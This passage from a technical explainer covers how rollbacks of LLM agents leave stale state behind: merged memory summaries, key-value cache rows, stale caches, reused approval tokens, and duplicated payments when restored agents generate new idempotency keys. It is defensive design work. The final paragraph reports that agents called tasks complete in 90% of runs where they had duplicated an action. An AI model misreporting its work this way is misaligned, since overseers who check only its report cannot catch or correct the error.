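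### Summaries that outlast their sources

Deleting the source of a false memory may not delete the memory. Suppose the agent noted at 10:00 that 40 customers were getting 15%. At 10:15, a routine clean-up merged this note with others into "our regular customers usually get 15%". Deleting the original note at 10:45 doesn't change the merged note, because it is stored separately and nothing recomputes it. Other records, such as a customer profile or a search index, can retain the 15% in the same way.

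The summary may be more persuasive than the note because it has no date and doesn't refer to a particular promotion. *Always-On Agents* also warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence because a search ranks it higher. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a related problem. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how the agent could use it. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. A label that identifies the source could also help with rollbacks, because a system such as MemTX needs that link to withdraw the summary.

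Restoring a full snapshot avoids the problem for everything in it, because the 09:59 version predates both the note and the summary. But ChronoMem's search index can be a separate store. ChronoMem updates it after the rollback on a best-effort basis, so a failed update might leave the undone entries in the index.

### Traces in the key-value cache

An undone event can still influence the model through the key-value cache, even after it is gone from the context and long-term memory. To produce each new token, a language model uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. The server stores these in the cache because computing them again at every step would be slow.

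In one standard form, the comparison at a single point in the model is

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $q$ belongs to the new token, $K$ and $V$ contain the stored keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. Each earlier token has one row in $K$ and one in $V$. If a rollback shortens the text but the server keeps the rows from the abandoned branch, those rows still affect the result. The harness would send a clean context, and a log of its requests would show nothing wrong.

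Shah and Kathrotia report an earlier audit of this effect in seven families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Leftover cache contents changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Restoring a copy of the cache from the right turn also removed the influence, without recomputing everything.

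The 25 cases are good evidence that the effect exists, but they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The effect requires a server session that keeps its cache when a branch is aborted. Many servers instead reuse cached results only where the new text matches the old text token for token, and Shah and Kathrotia expect few problems there. Someone who runs a model in a long-lived session should rebuild or restore the cache on every rollback. A customer of a hosted model usually can't inspect the cache and has to rely on the provider.

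### Separating useful memories from harmful ones

The tests of AgentRewind and RIR removed all the notes at once, so they can't show which notes helped and which did harm. The cause of the failure also usually stayed the same between attempts, so the notes had little chance to become outdated and mislead the agent.

A better experiment would start from recorded runs in which an agent made a mistake and somebody rolled back its actions. The researchers would restore the same state each time, with a fresh cache, and have reviewers sort the agent's memories by comparing them with that state. Each copy of the agent would then get no memories, only the lessons, only the false claims about the undone state, or the full old context with a notice about the rollback.

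Each copy would face one of two follow-up tasks. In one, the cause of the mistake is still there, such as last year's price list in the folder. In the other, the cause is gone and the action that was wrong is now right, for example because the company has since approved a 15% discount. The researchers would measure success and count how often the agent repeats the mistake, relies on something the rollback undid, or avoids an action that is now correct.

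Let $u$ be the gain in success from the lessons when the cause remains, $h$ the loss when it is gone, and $p$ the share of real rollbacks after which it remains. Counting only success rates, carrying the lessons over is worthwhile if

$$p\,u > (1-p)\,h.$$

If the false claims alone lowered success, that would be a good reason to remove them rather than rely on a notice. The researchers could also write each lesson with and without its condition. If "15% was wrong because the list was from last year" led to a smaller $h$ than "don't give 15%", that would support RIR's rule about conditions, and systems could then enforce the rule with a check instead of only a prompt.

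## Records, caches and effects outside the restored system

Stale copies can survive a rollback in ordinary business software as well as in a model's key-value cache. In the discount example, the user restores the customer database at 10:45, while logs, copies of the data, sent messages and approvals elsewhere stay as they are. Some of these should change to match the restored database, and others should not:

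| What the rollback leaves | In the discount example | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | The second agent's log of reading 15% | Keep the undone events and add the rollback |
| Caches, search indexes and replicas | A copy of a customer record that still shows 15% | Refresh from the restored database |
| Messages and payments | The email and the ten quotes | Compensate where possible, for example with a correction |
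| Used approvals and tokens | A manager's one-time approval, if the promotion needed one | Keep them used |

### Audit logs

An audit log lists who did what and when. An auditor can make sense of the 15% in the second agent's log if there is also an entry for 10:45 recording that the user restored the database to 09:59 and that this changed 40 discounts and three phone numbers. The colleague could also learn from this entry that she had lost work.

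Some applications keep their audit log in the same database as their data, so a full restore erases every entry about the mistake. Keeping those entries requires storing the log outside the restored system or copying it before the restore.

*Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. A system such as MemTX would need those links to find the ten quotes. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to keep enough evidence to distinguish committed, aborted, pending and compensated actions after a failure.

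Without a lasting record, people can lose track of an effect. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new access credential from a cloud service and fails before recording the credential's identifier. After a restore, the agent requests a second credential and manages only that one. The first credential stays active, and nobody knows to revoke it.

### A stale discount in a cache

Suppose the company's quoting software keeps copies of customer records in a cache for up to an hour, because reading the database every time is slow. When somebody changes a record through the company's customer application, the application deletes the cached copy. For one of the 40 customers, this could happen:

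1. At 10:00, the agent uses the application to raise the discount from 5% to 15%. The application deletes the old copy.
2. At 10:30, the second agent asks for the record. The cache has no copy, so the software reads 15% from the database and stores it until 11:30.
3. At 10:45, the user restores the database. The restore replaces the stored data directly, without going through the application, so nothing deletes the copy.
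4. At 10:50, a salesperson opens the record. The software finds a copy that has not expired and shows her 15%, although the database contains 5%.
5. At 11:30, the copy expires, and the next reader sees 5%.

For 45 minutes, anyone using the quoting software can repeat the mistake that the user has just undone.

The rollback can also delete the copies. It has to do this after the restore, because otherwise a request could read 15% from the database and put it back in the cache. Even then, a request that read the database before the restore may cache its result after the deletion.

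Version numbers don't fully solve this. Suppose the agent's change takes the record from version 7 to version 8, and the restore returns it to version 7. If somebody then sets the discount to 6%, the record is at version 8 again, and a cached copy of the old version 8 looks up to date. The system needs a second number that goes up with every restore and is never rolled back. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent on recovery after crashes, uses such an "incarnation number" to tell new messages from lost ones that may have had the same sequence number. A cache that checks both numbers would also reject the late result from before the restore.

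Search indexes and replicas (copies of a database, often used to spread the load) need the same refresh. Reversing the agent's changes with ordinary updates makes this easier, because indexes and replicas that follow the database's changes should receive the reversals like any other update. A cache that only the application clears could still be out of date.

Agents are more likely to repeat a completed action when lookups return out-of-date data. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services that sometimes carried out a request without confirming it. Some lookups showed new data immediately and others only after two or three minutes. When the confirmation was lost and the agent checked before trying again, it duplicated the action in 0.8% of cases with immediate lookups and 13.4% with delayed ones.

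When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated fewer actions than when they could check for themselves. Li did not test restores, but this result is a reason to take a search index offline until it matches the restored database.

### Saved text that refers to "now"

A restored context can also go out of date even if its words stay the same. Suppose the agent plans at the checkpoint to offer a promotion to "customers whose contracts are currently active". If somebody restores the checkpoint three weeks later, the same words refer to different customers.

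Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references of this kind in the runs from their study of five tools. The most frequent were "now" (222 cases) and "current state" (178). Others included "this environment", "previous run" and "here". Such wording is common, but the count doesn't measure how often a restore changed the meaning of a reference enough to affect the result.

The researchers recommend saving concrete values, such as a time, an identifier or a version number. This makes a restored plan easier to reproduce, but it can also preserve something that should have changed. In their earlier example, a former employee receives sensitive documents because the checkpoint contained a concrete list of recipients. A safer checkpoint would also record when the value was correct and the rule behind it, so the agent could apply the rule again before acting.

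### The output commit problem

Researchers studying crash recovery have long dealt with effects that a system can't take back. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. The output commit problem is the need to make sure, before releasing such output, that the system can recover the state that produced it despite any later failure.

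For example, a model decides to pay supplier R, the harness sends the payment, and the machine crashes before the decision is saved. After the restart, the model may choose supplier L. The payment to R has already gone out, but the recovered system has no record of why.

Let $D(m)$ be the set of events that an output $m$ depends on, and let $L$ be the set of events already logged in storage that survives a crash. The system may release $m$ only if

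$$D(m) \subseteq L.$$

The harness therefore has to save the model's decision before it sends the payment. It should also save each incoming message before the agent uses it, because the sender may not be able to repeat it. Saving this data delays output and may slow the program.

After a crash, the harness has to reuse the model's saved response, as Crab does, instead of asking the model again.

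The rule protects against crashes, but not against a user who deliberately rolls back further. In the discount example, even if the harness had saved everything before sending the email at 10:00, a rollback to 09:59 would still leave no record of the email in the restored state. To handle deliberate rollbacks, the system has to either hold output back until nobody is likely to want a rollback, as Cordon tries to do, or keep a list of its outputs that a rollback doesn't change.

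### Acting before saving, and saving before acting

Even if the harness has saved the decision, it still has to record that the action is complete. It can do this before or after the action, and a failure between the two steps causes trouble either way:

- If the harness pays first and fails before saving, the restored record shows no payment, and the agent pays again.
- If the harness saves "paid" first and fails before paying, the restored record shows a payment that never happened, and the agent skips it.

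Wu and colleagues compared acting before saving a checkpoint with saving before acting in 96 workflows where an agent made a payment, sent a message, or created or changed a resource. They caused a failure between the two steps in every workflow and then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and saving first did so in 93. Changing the order therefore doesn't help once such a failure happens. The failure may be rare in practice, so everyday rates could be lower.

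One of the three kinds of support the researchers name is a transaction that carries out the action and saves its record together, as Planarian does for database updates. This is rarely possible when the action is a payment handled by an outside company and the checkpoint is stored on the harness's own machine.

A stable idempotency key makes it safe to repeat an action. Before paying an invoice, for example, the harness saves the planned payment and its key, and then sends the request with that key. If the harness fails before saving the result, it sends the same request again after restarting. The service either returns the result of the earlier payment or makes the payment now, so the supplier receives the money only once.

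Like the execution record described earlier, a durable effect record survives a rollback, so a restored agent can use it to skip actions that were already completed. But the record may contain a request with no outcome, and someone then has to query the service to find out what happened.

Checking whether a request took effect does not always prevent an agent from duplicating it. Li considers a request that times out at time $t_0$ but takes effect at $t_0+\delta$. If lookups show new data only after a delay of $\lambda$, every lookup before $t_0+\delta+\lambda$ gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. An agent that would eventually resend a lost request will also resend this one if $\delta$ is long enough. In the tests, the six strongest models duplicated 0.5% of actions that a lookup could confirm, but 56% of those that were still in progress.

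If the service guarantees a maximum processing time $\Delta$, the agent can wait until $t_0+\Delta+\lambda$ before it checks. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, making agents wait two minutes raised the share of runs that did every action exactly once from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84% even with a one-hour wait, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys that the software attached automatically, the share was 94%, and runs took 1.5 minutes.

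### When a restored agent writes a new key

Developers of agent frameworks often recommend idempotency keys for calls that an agent may repeat. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues point out that this assumes the repeated call will be identical to the original. An ordinary program can usually guarantee that by reading the saved key and sending the same request. A restored agent may instead write the request from scratch, including the key.

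In their example, an agent has to transfer \$500 to Bob. It makes up a reference number and the bank completes the transfer, but the agent crashes before the harness saves a new checkpoint. The restored agent's state shows the payment as still due, so the agent makes up another reference number. The bank has never received this number, so it makes a second transfer, and Bob has now received \$1,000 in total. The bank's duplicate check worked as designed, and each transfer looks legitimate on its own.

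The researchers tested this with Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but a test of one model and one kind of payment, with ten trials per condition, is weak evidence of how often they happen elsewhere. The researchers also list public reports of repeated or stale tool effects from users of 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent again and cards charged twice. Some of these reports concern ordinary retries rather than restores.

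Li's results look much better at first. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault. When the first request had a key and its effect came late, agents reused the key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. They changed the key in two retries, and both caused duplicates.

The difference is probably that Li's agents still had their first request in their context and could copy the key. The rollback in *ACRFence* removed the first request from the context, so even a careful model could not have known which key to use. The key therefore has to come from software outside the restored state.

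### Matching new requests with old ones

One option is to compute the key from the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

$$k=\operatorname{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{content},\ \text{time slot}).$$

A hash turns its input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. The restored agent gets the old key if it writes exactly the same content within the same time slot. If it changes "Invoice 17" to "Invoice no. 17", or the rollback comes in the next slot, the key is new and the supplier may be paid twice. But if the user wants two identical payments within one slot, the service will make only one.

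*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from fields the tool's developer chooses. For a payment, these could be the invoice number and the recipient, so a differently worded note would not change the key.

*ACRFence* proposes using a language model to compare requests. Software between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a model would compare each new call with this log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times:

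- If the new call means the same as the old one, the software returns the recorded answer without running the call again.
- If the meaning differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the software blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier one. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch.
- If the call would reuse an approval or token that the agent has already used, the software warns the agent first.

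This would need no special rules for each tool, but Zheng and colleagues did not implement it in the paper, so its error rate is unknown. If the model mistook April's rent for a repeat of March's, the landlord would not get paid. If it mistook a repeated payment for a new one, the agent could start a branch and pay twice.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested a more predictable alternative that uses fixed rules for each tool to convert requests with the same effect into one standard form. On 648 pairs of requests, this reduced the share of equivalent requests that were treated as new from 13.9% to 0.9%, and it never merged two requests with different effects. Somebody has to write the rules for each tool, but for payments this seems a better starting point than an untested model.

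### Approvals that must stay used

In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues also tested whether an agent can reuse a one-time token, a digital proof of approval, after a rollback. A service that kept no list of used tokens accepted reused ones in both attempts, while a service that kept a list rejected every reuse.

A list of used tokens does not prevent a repeated action if the agent can get a new token for the same approval. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user approves one transfer of \$500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent asks again, and the software issues a new token, which is not on the list. Across 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8%. After a restart or a handover to another agent, the figure was 24%.

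The researchers therefore count uses of the approval itself. Their ledger has one entry for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation, with the number of permitted uses, $b$. Before an action, the ledger marks one use as "prepared" and creates a key for it. Two requests can't claim the same use. After the service confirms the action, the ledger marks the use as "committed". If the system crashes in between, it continues with the same use and the same key. This gives

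$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admitted}} \le N_{\text{issued}} \le b,$$

where the three counts are the effects that occurred, the uses that the ledger let through and the uses that it made available.

The first inequality holds only if the service recognises repeated keys. In 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the software, no duplicates occurred with such a service. Duplicates did occur with a service that ignored the keys.

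The guarantee also requires that the ledger of used approvals is never rolled back. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token used to create a snapshot reappeared after a restore and could not be revoked. This limits the case for restoring everything to one moment, because a wider recovery boundary is more likely to include the ledger. The ledger has to stay outside that boundary, like the authorisation log that Zheng and colleagues' exact checker consults.

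### What services would have to offer

The harness can store keys, logs and approvals safely, but it can't make an outside service use them. To close the remaining gaps, services would need to offer the following:

| Service | What it would have to offer | What this would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Any service that accepts changes | A key on every change | Repeated payments and messages |
| The same services | A way to look up a request's outcome, with stated limits on delays | Retries while a request is still in progress |
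| Payment and booking services | Cancellations and refunds that also accept keys | Repeated refunds |
| Approval services | A record of used approvals that no restore resets | Reuse of an old approval |
| Databases | A restore number, and a notice to caches, indexes and replicas | Stale copies |

Keys would probably do the most to prevent duplicates. In Li's simulated services, which follow common industry conventions, only two of the eleven kinds of change that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When all eleven did, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with nothing else altered. The Model Context Protocol already lets a service label a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Li argues that the protocol should also include a standard field for keys, a lookup for every change and stated limits on delays.

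The service also has to keep keys for as far back as a rollback can go. *Agent-First Tool API* keeps them for 24 hours by default, while Replit's restores of live data can reach back seven days. If somebody restored an app to its state three days ago, just before a payment, a service that deletes keys after a day would treat the repeated payment as new, even if the harness had saved the right key.

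If a service accepts no keys, the harness can check for the earlier action before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calls this best-effort protection, because two simultaneous retries can still produce duplicates. For a payment, the harness should then ask a person before retrying. A person who checks only the agent's final report may miss a duplicate. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.
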